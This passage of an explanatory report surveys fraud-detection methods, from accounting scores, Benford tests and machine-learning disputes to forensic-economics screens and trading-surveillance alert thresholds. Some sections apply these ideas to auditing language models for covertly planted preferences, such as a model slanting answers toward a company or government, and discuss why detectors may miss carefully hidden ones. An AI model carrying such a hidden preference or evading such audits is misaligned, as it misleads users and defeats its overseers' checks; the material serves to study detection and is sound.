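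The cumulative normal distribution converts the score to a probability of fraud, which is 13.4% for Kangmei. The probability at the cut-off is just under 4%, so even if these estimates are right, most companies near the cut-off are innocent. A cut-off that low makes sense only if missing a fraud costs far more than a false alarm.

*Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research* (Beneish, 2023) gives other examples. The score flagged the German payments company Wirecard in 2017 (−1.16), three years before its shares collapsed. It flagged the Indian outsourcing firm Satyam in 2007 (0.70) but not in 2008 (−1.84, just below the cut-off), and Satyam confessed in January 2009. The score also missed the telecoms company WorldCom in 2001 (−2.65) and the British contractor Carillion in 2016 (−2.11). The asset-quality ratio leaves out property and equipment, so it did not pick up the running costs that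 WorldCom had recorded as investment in its network.

Some users apply a lower cut-off of about −2.2, which flags far more companies. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* reports that a third of 25,468 Greek companies exceeded it in 2011–2012. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) found that about six in ten large US companies did in 1998–2000.

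### The F-Score

Dechow and colleagues examined 2,190 SEC releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. They compared these with listed companies in general instead of a matched group, so that the error rates would be closer to what a user would face. Their F-Score divides a company's estimated probability of misstatement by the average probability, so a score of 2 means twice the average risk. The basic version uses seven variables, including accruals, changes in receivables and inventories, and whether the company has been raising money. Fuller versions add variables such as share-price data and unusual cuts in staff.

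About 20% of listed companies have a fraud score above 1.4, compared with more than half of those that misstate their accounts, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If 0.7% of companies are misstating their accounts, fewer than 2% of the companies that score above 1.4 are doing so.

Dechow and colleagues also found that F-Scores climb for up to three years before a misstatement. Managers may use up the legal ways of raising reported profits before they break the rules. The F-Score can therefore give early warning, but it also flags optimistic managers who never break them.

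### Benford's law

Benford's law offers a test that, unlike both scores, does not depend on known cases. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. Steady growth can produce this pattern. A company whose sales grow by 10% a year takes about seven years to go from £100 million to £200 million, but only about one to go from £900 million to £1 billion, so its annual sales figures start with a 1 more often than with a 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the digits too evenly, so an auditor can look for invented figures by comparing the first digits in a set of accounts with the expected shares.

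The Benford's law test works better on thousands of invoices than on a company's published accounts. Among 100 figures, about 30 should start with a 1, but chance alone will often produce anything from 21 to 39. Genuine figures may also depart from Benford's law, for instance if a firm sells most of its products at £9.99. The test is also unlikely to detect a real expense recorded in the wrong place, as at WorldCom, or a debt that the company left out.

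Walker (2022), in *Compared to What?*, tested a Benford measure similar to one sold to accountants. It predicted misstatements less well than either the F-Score or picking the companies with the fastest-growing sales. The Benford Online Bibliography lists a 2025 paper by Cano-Rodríguez and colleagues titled *Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy*.

### Machine learning and a disputed improvement

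In 2020 Yang Bao and four colleagues reported that machine learning could detect fraud much better than the older scores, and summarised the work in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They reasoned that existing theories of fraud might be incomplete, so they used 28 raw items from the accounts instead of ratios that experts had chosen. Their method, RUSBoost, combines many decision trees, each concentrating on the companies that earlier trees got wrong. It also discards most of the honest companies at random during training, so that they do not vastly outnumber the rare frauds.

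Bao and colleagues trained the model on earlier years, scored the companies in each year from 2003 to 2008, and checked the riskiest 1%. They found 16 known fraud cases, compared with 9 for a model based on the F-Score's ratios. Fraud cases made up 4.5% of the companies they checked, compared with about 0.7% of the data overall.

Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, traced most of this improvement to the data. A fraud often lasts several years, so the same company can appear in both the training and the test years, and a flexible model may identify the company instead of the fraud. Bao and colleagues had meant to prevent this by relabelling such companies as honest in the training years. But if a company's records had a gap, they gave the same fraud different identification numbers before and after it, so the company was not relabelled. The car-parts maker Delphi,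 for example, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004, and the model correctly flagged it in 2003 and 2004 after training on its earlier years.

Only 17 of the 413 frauds had split numbers, but they accounted for 10 of the 16 hits. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model found 9 cases and its precision fell to 2.5%, below the 2.6% that Bao and colleagues reported for the older approach.

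Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*, defended their treatment of the data, but in 2022 they published a correction. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, gives the corrected results as 10 cases for the new model and 8 for the older one. The new model still ranks a random fraud above a random honest company more often, about 72% of the time compared with 67%. But it does 13% worse on a measure of how well it orders the riskiest 1%, which matters more to investigators because they have time only for the top of the list. The journal's inquiry did not establish misconduct. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, calls the inquiry inadequate, though he edits the journal that published Walker's critique.

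Bao and colleagues also trained their model on some labels that a real user could not have had at the time of the test. They left two years between training and test data because the first public sign of a fraud takes about that long to appear on average. SEC releases take about five years, so some of the training labels came from releases that the SEC had not yet issued in the test year.

*Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection* (Walker, 2021) made a wider comparison, testing another popular tree-based method on a large set of financial variables. The F-Score performed well. Among the riskiest companies, the simple screen on sales growth did about as well as the complicated methods.

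More recent studies report high detection rates. *Unearthing Financial Statement Fraud* (2026) describes a model that uses news coverage and evidence from similar companies to detect 98.2% of the frauds that regulators announced. CoBS Insights' *Predicting Fraud Before It Happens* (2026) reports detecting 88% of US companies that go on to commit fraud, often up to four years ahead. These rates mean little without the false-positive rate, since a test that flagged every company would detect every fraud.

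*Financial statement fraud detection via large language models* (2025) represents the paragraphs of company reports as numbers and tracks how they change from year to year. This method beat competing methods on average on reports from 1995 to 2024. *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning* (2025) finds that investors do better with models that forecast misstatements than with models that detect past ones.

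Results from different countries are hard to compare because the fraud labels depend on what each country's regulator records. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) uses 48,746 annual records from Chinese companies, of which 6,790 (14%) are labeled fraudulent. That is about 20 times the rate in Bao and colleagues' US data, so a model with the same detection and false-positive rates in both countries would have much higher precision in China.

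### Who can afford the false alarms

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) compares seven fraud scores by what their errors cost. The newer scores caught more frauds but flagged more honest companies, and even the best scores raised over 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught.

Beneish later illustrated the problem with data from 1979 to 2016, which contain about 310 fraudulent companies and 136,000 annual records without known fraud. A score that catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags 40% of the other records catches 217 frauds and raises 54,400 false alarms, or about 250 for each fraud. Catching a fraud saves an auditor $156 million on average, and a false alarm costs $1.2 million, so the auditor breaks even at 130 false alarms per fraud. At 250 per fraud, the total saving is about $34 billion and the total cost is $65 billion. A few very large cases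 also raise the average saving. With the median saving of $6.5 million and the median cost of $0.3 million, the auditor breaks even at only about 22 false alarms per fraud.

Beneish and Vorst reached different verdicts for different users:

- **Auditors:** All seven scores cost too much, even among groups of companies where misreporting was more likely.
- **Investors:** The M-Score gave a net benefit, as did the F-Score at a higher cut-off. The others paid off only among companies at extreme risk of misreporting.
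- **Regulators:** Several of the scores were worth using.

An auditor has to investigate every flagged client carefully. Beneish worked with large accounting firms and learned that their lawyers resisted fraud scores because they feared litigation over false alarms, according to the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches. An investor can buy another company's shares without having to prove fraud, and loses only the extra return that the flagged shares might have earned. A regulator can limit the total cost by starting with the highest scores and stopping when it runs out of staff. Companies under mistaken suspicion also usually lose relatively little market value, even though outsiders may get a hint of an inquiry when the SEC refuses a freedom-of-information request.

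Beneish has a stake in this comparison, since he designed the M-Score. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* (Feng, Shan and Taylor, 2017), by contrast, argues that researchers worry too much about false alarms, because missing an overstatement costs an auditor far more than some extra analysis. But it assumes that a miss costs 10 to 50 times as much as a false alarm, less than the 130 times that Beneish's averages imply.

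The base rates differ more. Feng and colleagues assume that 1% to 4% of accounts are fraudulent, compared with about 0.2% in Beneish's data. With the same 70% detection rate and 40% false-alarm rate, a score would raise 57 false alarms for each fraud it caught at a base rate of 1%, but only 14 at 4%. Whether a score is worth using therefore depends heavily on how much fraud there is, including undetected fraud.

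### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

Until 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. Then its client Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in a fraud scandal, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely, as did journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

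Dyck and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, then

share of fraud normally detected = exposure rate at other companies / exposure rate at former Andersen clients

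The published results imply that auditors exposed 7 frauds among 353 former Andersen clients (1.98%) and 14 among 2,404 other companies (0.58%). The second rate divided by the first is 0.29. The same ratio is 0.34 for corrections of past accounts (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities-fraud lawsuits, and 0.52 for SEC cases. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate combines the first two measures, because new auditors were in a good position to find such problems. It is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two thirds of fraud normally stays hidden.

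The first assumption was checked by comparing Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from before the collapse. There was no sign that the clients were worse. In 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups' exposure rates no longer differed significantly.

The second assumption is almost certainly false, but any frauds the scrutiny missed would push the share that normally stays hidden above two thirds. The estimate could also be too high, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting judgement calls that they would usually have let pass. Seven cases is also a small sample.

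In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dyck and colleagues divide this by 0.33 to estimate that 10% commit it each year, with a range of 7% to 14%. The ratio for securities-fraud lawsuits themselves, 0.47, would give about 7%. The fraud is called "alleged" because the companies settled these cases before any court ruled on intent.

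### What hidden cases do to a score

A score trained on SEC cases estimates the chance that a company commits fraud and gets caught:

P(caught fraud | accounts) = P(fraud | accounts) × P(caught | fraud, accounts)

Some frauds are more likely to be exposed than others, which can distort a score's ranking of companies. If every fraud had the same one-in-three chance of exposure, the estimated probabilities would be too low but the ranking would be right. Dechow and colleagues point out that the SEC has a limited budget and picks cases with strong evidence, often after a company has admitted a mistake or the press has raised questions. The SEC may also favour cases in which the share price fell sharply. Suppose two kinds of fraud are equally common, but one is exposed 60% of the time and the other 5%. A score trained on exposed cases would give companies with signs of the first kind a probability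 12 times as high as companies with equally clear signs of the second.

Testing the score on more SEC cases will not reveal this bias, because the test data also count hidden frauds as honest companies. In Beneish's illustration, if the 310 known frauds are a third of the total, another 620 are hidden. If the score catches hidden frauds as often as known ones, it will flag 434 of the 620, and false alarms will fall from 250 to 83 per fraud caught. If it is no more likely to flag a hidden fraud than an honest company, it will flag 248, giving 116 false alarms per fraud caught and a true detection rate of 50% instead of 70%. The data do not show which case is closer to the truth.

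At the average costs above, an auditor could break even at either ratio, but only if catching a hidden fraud saved as much as catching a known one. Much of an auditor's saving comes from avoiding the lawsuits and other losses that follow when a fraud comes to light, and a fraud that would have stayed hidden brings no lawsuit. Investors still lose money from hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues use earlier estimates that an undetected fraud destroys about 11% of a company's share value, compared with 25% for a detected one.

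### Models without confirmed cases

Auditors of language models have few or no confirmed cases of covertly planted preferences, so they cannot fit a score to real ones or measure how many it would miss. Researchers can plant preferences themselves, but a detector trained on those may work only on the kinds that researchers thought of. The first confirmed cases would have the same bias as the SEC's. They would probably be crude, such as a model that praises one company in every answer, and a detector trained on them could be weakest against carefully hidden preferences.

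One alternative is to train a detector on unlabelled data so that it learns what is normal. *Is the use of raw accounting data* tested neural networks trained this way on 15 years of company data, and they failed to beat RUSBoost except in very specific circumstances. Another alternative is to test for a regularity that honest behaviour should produce, for instance by swapping politicians' names in a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. A change might have an innocent explanation, just as a departure from Benford's law might.

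The Andersen method could help estimate how much routine checks miss. It needs a group that receives much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to guilt. A website that hosts thousands of fine-tuned models could choose 1,000 at random for expensive audits. If the audits found planted preferences in six of those models, and routine checks found them in two of every 1,000 others, then routine checks would catch at most about a third of cases. With only six cases, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. There are far too few leading commercial models for even such a rough comparison.

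## Statistical screens that exposed unreported manipulation

A statistical screen compares the records of many people or firms with a prediction of what honest behaviour would produce. Unlike a fraud score, it does not need confirmed cases to learn from. Economists have applied screens to share quotes, executive pay, mutual fund orders and interest rates. This work is called forensic economics, which is also the title of a 2012 survey by the economist Eric Zitzewitz.

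### Nasdaq's missing eighths

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, competing dealers each posted a bid, at which they would buy a share, and a higher ask, at which they would sell one. Small customers usually traded at the best bid or ask, so the gap between the two, called the inside spread, was a cost to them. Someone who bought 100 shares and immediately sold them would lose $12.50 if the inside spread was an eighth, and $25 if it was a quarter.

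Dealers with no reason to prefer particular eighths should use odd ones (such as $20⅛) about as often as even ones (such as $20¼). In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple. If every dealer in a stock quotes only in even eighths, the inside spread cannot fall below 25 cents, which benefits the dealers at their customers' expense.

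Christie and Schultz found that the likely innocent explanations did not account for the pattern. These included traders using round prices to save time in negotiation, and dealers needing wide spreads in stocks that trade little or carry more risk. They had started with data from 1991 and found the same pattern in data from early 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). The rare odd-eighth quotes typically disappeared within two minutes. The two economists stressed that they had no conclusive proof of collusion. An executive of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq, accepted that spreads were almost never below a quarter but called the study "slanderous". He cited research from Australia as evidence that spreads settle at that level naturally.

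Within days of the press reports in May 1994, almost all dealers in Microsoft and Apple began using odd eighths. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that spreads fell by nearly half. Dealers' costs cannot have halved that quickly, so costs alone had not kept the spreads wide.

Other economists doubted that dozens of rival dealers could sustain a conspiracy. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, blamed preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best displayed price, so posting a better price wins little business. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, built a model in which competition among dealers need not push spreads down to cost. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*,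 studied 472 stocks that had moved to other exchanges. If high costs explained the wide spreads, the spreads should have stayed wide after the move, but they fell most in stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, and *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* later disputed his inference using 1,044 such moves.

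Investigators settled most of the factual questions with evidence that no economist had. The SEC obtained thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and questioned traders under oath. The traders described a convention: if dealers' own bids and asks in a stock were at least 75 cents apart, everyone should quote it in even eighths. Some dealers who broke the convention received harassing calls or found that others would not trade with them. Christie and Schultz could not have worked out this rule because they had no data on individual dealers' spreads. People in the business already knew about the convention before the screen revealed it to outsiders. A traders' association had printed in its newsletter in 1989 that breaking it was "UNETHICAL", and the SEC found that the NASD had known of signs of the convention by 1990.

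Twenty-four dealers settled the Department of Justice's price-fixing case, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996). They had to record 3.5% of their traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week, and have compliance staff listen to the recordings. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later found that dealers quoted on odd price steps more often when they could post quotes anonymously, as one would expect if fear of retaliation had kept them from doing so.

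### Stock options dated with hindsight

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so a lower price that day makes the option worth more. Backdating means choosing the official grant date afterwards. A company that decides to grant options on 30 June, when its shares cost $50, might date the grant 9 June, when they cost $40. The executive then gets a hidden discount of $10 a share.

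In 1997, David Yermack found that share prices tended to rise after executives were granted stock options, and concluded that executives arranged to receive the options just before good news. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, collected 5,977 grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002 and found a sharper pattern. He measured each company's abnormal return, the change in its share price minus the change predicted from broad market movements. For grants with no regular annual date, the abnormal return averaged −3% over the 30 trading days before the grant and almost +4% over the 30 days after it. For grants made at about the same time each year, the averages were only about −1% and +1%.

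Choosing such good days in advance would have taken remarkable foresight. Executives may well know their own company's coming news, but they are unlikely to know what the whole stock market will do next week. Lie therefore examined the part of each return that market movements predicted, and compared it with the same company's returns around five random dates. This part was also unusually low before grants and unusually high after them. Backdating easily explains this pattern, because anyone who picks a low price with hindsight will tend to pick a day when the whole market was low. Among grants dated within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's grant, which left little freedom to choose the date, the market effect was not statistically significant.

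Lie acknowledged that some executives might be able to forecast the market. His method also needed a lot of data. When he tested nine years separately, the market's rise in the two days after irregular grants had the expected sign in eight but was clearly significant in only one. He warned that the method might be useless for identifying which firms were backdating.

A change in the law allowed a better test of backdating. Executives could often wait until after the end of the financial year to report their options, but from 29 August 2002 they had to report them within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared large companies before and after the change. Before it, abnormal returns were −5.6% in the 30 days before a grant and +3.7% in the 30 days after. Under the new rule, they shrank to about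 −1% and +1%. For grants that executives reported within one day, no significant pattern remained.

Companies may have behaved better after 2002 because the Enron scandal had put them under scrutiny, but that does not explain why the pattern persisted among late filers. Companies that file promptly may be more honest in general, but such a difference does not explain why the pattern shrank so much in August 2002.

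Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was. For each of 39,888 grants, they subtracted the share's return in the 20 trading days before the grant from its return in the 20 days after. Among honest grants, about half of these differences should be negative. If manipulated grants make up a share p of the total and always have positive differences, the share of negative differences, q, is

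q = 0.5 × (1 − p), and so p = 1 − 2q

About 43.2% of the differences were negative, so p was 13.6%. To check the assumption about honest grants, they ran the same calculation on random dates and found that slightly more than half of the differences were negative. Using that figure instead of half would raise the estimate to about 17%. For grants filed within a day, which executives could hardly have backdated, the formula gave only 0.3%.

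They also estimated that 29.2% of the 7,774 companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under official investigation. In U.S. *Senate Hearing 109-1072*, a senator called Lie's research groundbreaking. Others had noticed backdating before Lie. The SEC accused a software company, Peregrine Systems, of a similar practice in June 2003 and opened an inquiry at another, Mercury Interactive, in November 2004, the month Lie completed his paper.

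### Fund orders that matched the evening's news

Most American mutual funds calculate their share price once a day, at 4 p.m. New York time. Orders that arrive later must get the next day's price. Late trading means placing an order after 4 p.m. and still getting that day's price, which lets the trader profit from the evening's news at the expense of the fund's other investors.

Zitzewitz (2003), in *How Widespread is Late Trading in Mutual Funds?*, reasoned that honest orders could not be related to market moves after 4 p.m., since nobody can reliably predict them. He compared daily flows of money into and out of funds with changes in the price of S&P 500 futures, which trade into the night. In the 2004 revision, which covers 1998 to 2003, international funds took in extra money worth about 0.3% of their assets, on average, on days when futures rose by 1% between 4:15 and 9 p.m. Flows showed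 no such link to price changes after 9 p.m.

He considered three other explanations:

- **Errors in the data:** Some funds' figures might belong to the following day. But then flows should also have matched price changes after 9 p.m.
- **Insider trading:** Executives with early knowledge of company results might have bought funds. But the link was no weaker when he left out the weeks in which most companies report their results.
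- **Reverse causation:** Money flowing into funds might have pushed up the market. But $1 billion flowing into international funds would have had to raise the S&P 500 by 0.32%, which is far too much to be plausible.

Unlike Lie's companies, the fund managers could be tested individually. Of 71 fund families (groups of funds with the same manager), 40 showed a significant link in their international funds. Chance alone should produce three or four, and only two families showed a significant link in the opposite direction. A significant link did not prove a manager's guilt, because brokers and other intermediaries had sometimes submitted the late orders without the manager's knowledge. Zitzewitz estimated that long-term investors lost a total of about $400 million a year.

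Zitzewitz's first draft appeared in September 2003, the month New York's attorney general publicly accused the hedge fund Canary Capital Partners of late trading. Zitzewitz took his 9 p.m. limit from that complaint, so his screen's main contribution was to show how far late trading extended beyond Canary. *Mutual fund industry disputes trading study* reports that an industry lobby group criticised his method. Later evidence supported him, as the link was about three times stronger at firms that regulators had cited for late trading. But he noted that regulators had used similar methods to find or confirm their cases, so this evidence was not fully independent of his own.

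### LIBOR: a screen that raised no alarm

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark that determined the interest on loans and financial contracts worldwide. Every day, each bank on a panel of large banks submitted the rate at which it could borrow from other banks, and LIBOR was an average of the middle submissions. During the financial crisis, a bank that submitted a high rate risked looking weak. *The Libor Scandal* describes a telephone call in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York heard about this worry, and suggests that the New York Fed's subsequent briefing note prompted more press reports about possible manipulation.

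On 29 May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* alleged that several banks were submitting LIBOR rates that were too low given the price of insurance against their default. *Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012), which first circulated in August 2008, tested the allegation by comparing LIBOR with other short-term borrowing rates, studying individual banks' submissions, and comparing those submissions with the insurance prices. Some submissions looked odd, but overall the evidence did not point to material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate.

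In June 2012 Barclays was fined $450 million for trying to manipulate LIBOR, both upwards and downwards, over at least four years. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal* quotes an email in which a trader asked for the three-month rate to be "as high as possible". The colleague who submitted the bank's rates offered 5.37%, and the trader settled for 5.36%. Small adjustments, up on some days and down on others, largely cancel out in an average. An attempt that fails to move the benchmark can't be detected in it either, so the 2008 result could be right about the rate even though traders were trying to influence it.

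The traders wanted to profit from contracts tied to LIBOR, whereas the press had suspected banks of trying to look healthy. Researchers already knew to look for these motives when *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* examined submissions from 2001 to 2012 and found evidence consistent with both. The evidence was stronger for banks that regulators later punished, and it disappeared after investigations began in 2010.

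### Honest behaviour, gains and comparisons

All four screens start with a prediction about honest behaviour, then identify who would profit from departing from it and where that person would have less reason or less chance to do so.

| Screen | What honesty predicts | Who gains otherwise | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christie and Schultz | A mix of odd and even eighths | Dealers | Stocks with similar trading but normal quotes |
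| Lie | Ordinary market returns around grants | Executives | Random dates and regular annual grants |
| Zitzewitz | No link between orders and evening prices | Late traders | Price changes after 9 p.m. |
| Abrantes-Metz and colleagues | Submissions in line with other borrowing costs | Banks that want to look sound | Other interest rates and insurance prices |

A comparison group with no opportunity to cheat works just as well for the test as one with no incentive. It is often easier to find, because groups with no incentive are rare and a rule or timetable may already have removed the opportunity in some cases. For example, a chief executive whose options are granted every 1 March wants a low price as much as any other chief executive, but cannot move the date.

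Researchers who ask who gains can also predict the direction of the effect. Lie looked specifically for prices that fell before grant dates and rose afterwards, so the opposite pattern would have counted against his hypothesis. The size of the gain is a less reliable guide to where the effect will be strongest. In Zitzewitz's data the link was strongest in international funds, where late trading added little to the profit the same traders could make legally from out-of-date prices. He suggested that large traders were already trading late in American funds, where it was more profitable, and extended the practice to international ones.

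### Objections to screens

Successful screens become well known, but no one counts the failed ones. Christie and Schultz "stumbled across" their pattern, according to Vanderbilt University's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*. If researchers tested 1,000 honest markets for oddities that occur by chance once in 100 times, about ten would look suspicious, and researchers would be most likely to write about those ten. The best protection against such false positives is to test a suspicion on data that was not used to form it. Christie and Schultz did this with their 1994 quotes, and Heron and Lie did it more convincingly by showing that their pattern disappeared where backdating was nearly impossible. These checks support the particular findings but do not give a false-positive rate for screens in general.

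An anomaly also does not prove intent. The SEC wrote that parallel pricing alone is not necessarily illegal, and the Justice Department's settlement prohibits finding a violation from parallel conduct alone. Even after hearing the tapes, officials found no sign that all the dealers had ever expressly agreed. A screen is therefore a reason to open an inquiry, which requires less proof than finding a violation. It can also justify a general remedy that doesn't require accusing anyone. For example, the two-day reporting rule reduced backdating at thousands of companies, most of which never faced an investigation.

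The third objection is that manipulators can read a published screen and avoid it. Nasdaq's dealers changed their quotes within days, and late trading fell sharply once the investigations became public. But in both cases people avoided detection largely by giving up the practice. A few dealers could not have quoted in odd eighths as camouflage, because a single odd-eighth quote between two even ones narrows the inside spread to an eighth. An executive who backdates to the fifth-lowest price of the month instead of the lowest is harder to spot but also gains less. Screens offer less protection where disguise is easy, as it would be for a LIBOR trader who needs to move the rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Publicity without a threat of punishment may achieve nothing, since the pattern around option grants grew stronger in the years after Yermack described it.

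### What a model auditor would have to list

An auditor who looks for anything strange in a language model's answers has a very large number of possible tests to run. For example, if a model might favour any of 200 parties (people, companies or states) in 50 kinds of conversation, and might slant its answers in 20 ways, such as praising the party, disparaging its rivals or leaving out bad news, there are 200,000 combinations to test. If one test in 1,000 raises a false alarm, a model nobody had tampered with would produce about 200 of them. If each party has a stake in only five kinds of conversation, and only two kinds of slant would help it there, the auditor can cut the list to 2,000 tests and expect about two false alarms. Keeping only the 20 parties with the means to tamper with the model leaves 200 tests, and most audits of such a model would then raise no false alarms.

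To narrow the search like this, the auditor would have to write down, before looking at any answers:

- the parties that could have influenced the model's training or instructions, and what each of them wants;
- the conversations in which the model's answer could bring a party money, votes or protection from criticism;
- the answer that would help the party, and the answer to expect from a model without the preference;
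- similar conversations in which the party has nothing to gain, or a version of the model from before the party could have tampered with it.

A carmaker, for instance, gains if a model recommends its cars to someone about to buy one, but not if the model explains how an engine works. If the model's responses are favourable to the company in both conversations, the cause might simply be flattering text on the public web. Responses that are favourable only when a purchase is likely are more suspicious, though the carmaker's advertising is also aimed mainly at buyers and could have had the same effect through the training data. The auditor can ask the model thousands of new questions to distinguish between these explanations, whereas Lie could only study grants that companies had already made.

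The list can also mislead, because any party or motive missing from it goes untested. At LIBOR banks, the search for artificially low rates was poorly suited to catching traders who sometimes wanted high ones. A government might likewise want a model to praise it to foreign investors but exaggerate the military threat it poses when talking to a rival's diplomats. An auditor who averaged how favourably the model described that government across all conversations could find nothing unusual, so each motive needs its own test, with its own expected direction.

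## How trading surveillance teams set alerts and escalate cases

A broker's surveillance team has to decide every day which of the latest orders a person should review, whereas an economist can spend months testing one suspicion against old data. The team makes most of that decision in advance by choosing the conditions and thresholds for its alerts.

### A layering alert and its settings

An exchange records the time, price, quantity and account whenever a trader places, changes or cancels an order. A layering alert needs all of these records, because the deceptive orders never become trades. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022), a newsletter about firms' surveillance, reports that some firms left cancelled and amended orders out of their monitoring. Those firms could not have detected layering, whatever alert thresholds they chose.

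In the following invented sequence, account A wants to sell 2,000 shares. Other traders are bidding for 20,000 shares at £10.00 or less, and nobody else is offering shares below £10.03.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A offers 2,000 shares at £10.02 |
| 10:00:05 | A bids for 5,000 shares at £9.99 |
| 10:00:08 | A bids for 5,000 shares at £9.98 |
| 10:00:11 | A bids for 5,000 shares at £9.97 |
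| 10:00:20 | Another trader buys A's 2,000 shares at £10.02 |
| 10:00:24 | A cancels all three bids |

An alert for this pattern might have three conditions:

- The account's orders make up at least 30% of the shares on one side of the order book.
- While those orders stand, the account trades on the other side.
- Within 10 seconds of the trade, the account cancels at least 80% of the orders.

A's bids made up 15,000 of 35,000 shares, or 43%, and A cancelled all of them four seconds after the sale, so the alert goes off.

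Commercial systems use similar criteria. The trading firm Trillium's Surveyor program looks for short periods in which one trader accounts for much of the bidding or offering in a stock, according to Markets Media. (FINRA had earlier found that Trillium's own trading improperly baited other traders.) In Behavox's *FINRA on Algo Compliance, CAT, and the Future of Supervision and Surveillance*, a FINRA official describes a pattern of repeated quotes, a brief price movement, and trades that take advantage of it. Requiring a price movement would avoid many false alarms, but it would also miss attempts at layering that don't move the price. UK firms must report attempts too, according to the FCA's *How to report suspected market abuse as a firm or trading venue*.

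To see how the settings affect the number of alerts, suppose that eight accounts traded on one side of the order book and cancelled orders on the other that day, but only accounts A and E were layering.

| Account | Share of one side of the book | Share cancelled | Seconds from trade to cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (layering) | 43% | 100% | 4 |
| B | 35% | 90% | 8 |
| C | 31% | 85% | 2 |
| D | 28% | 100% | 3 |
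| E (layering) | 52% | 100% | 15 |
| F | 22% | 95% | 6 |
| G | 45% | 60% | 5 |
| H | 24% | 100% | 18 |

| Settings | Accounts flagged | Layering caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original (30% of the book, 80% cancelled, 10 seconds) | A, B, C | 1 of 2 |
| Minimum share of the book raised to 40% | A | 1 of 2 |
| Minimum share of the book lowered to 20% | A, B, C, D, F | 1 of 2 |
| Minimum cancellation lowered to 50% | A, B, C, G | 1 of 2 |
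| Time limit shortened to 3 seconds | C | 0 of 2 |
| Time limit extended to 20 seconds | A, B, C, E | 2 of 2 |
| All three loosened (20%, 50%, 20 seconds) | All eight | 2 of 2 |

Loosening all the conditions at once also flags H, which fails two of them and so isn't flagged when only one is loosened. With more conditions, there are more cases like H, so the number of alerts can jump when a team loosens several conditions at once.

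A team that reviews only flagged accounts would probably raise the minimum share to 40%, which would remove two false alarms and leave one correct alert. Extending the time limit would be better, since it would catch E without adding a false alarm, but the team can't know this until it looks at cases outside its current settings.

A manipulator who learned the alert settings could wait 11 seconds before cancelling, leave a quarter of the bids in place, or split them between two accounts with 21% of the book each. The first two tricks are risky because somebody may sell to the manipulator while the unwanted bids are still standing. A longer time limit therefore makes evasion riskier, though splitting the bids still adds little risk.

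### How far back to look for insider dealing

When a company's share price jumps after an announcement, an insider-dealing alert system usually searches for earlier trades that profited from the jump. The look-back window determines how far back it searches.

The FCA found a small number of firms whose alerts covered only the 24 hours before an announcement, because the firms had not considered how long the inside information might have existed. Takeover talks, for example, can go on for weeks, and these alerts would miss an adviser who bought shares at the start.

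A longer window brings in more innocent trades. If a broker's clients make 40 purchases of a stock a day, a one-day window returns 40 purchases and a 30-day window returns 1,200. The broker could keep the long window but review only purchases at least five times as large as the client's usual ones. If 3% of the purchases are that large, 36 remain, fewer than the one-day window returns. This filter would miss an insider who buys in normal amounts.

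### Baselines for instruments, clients and peer groups

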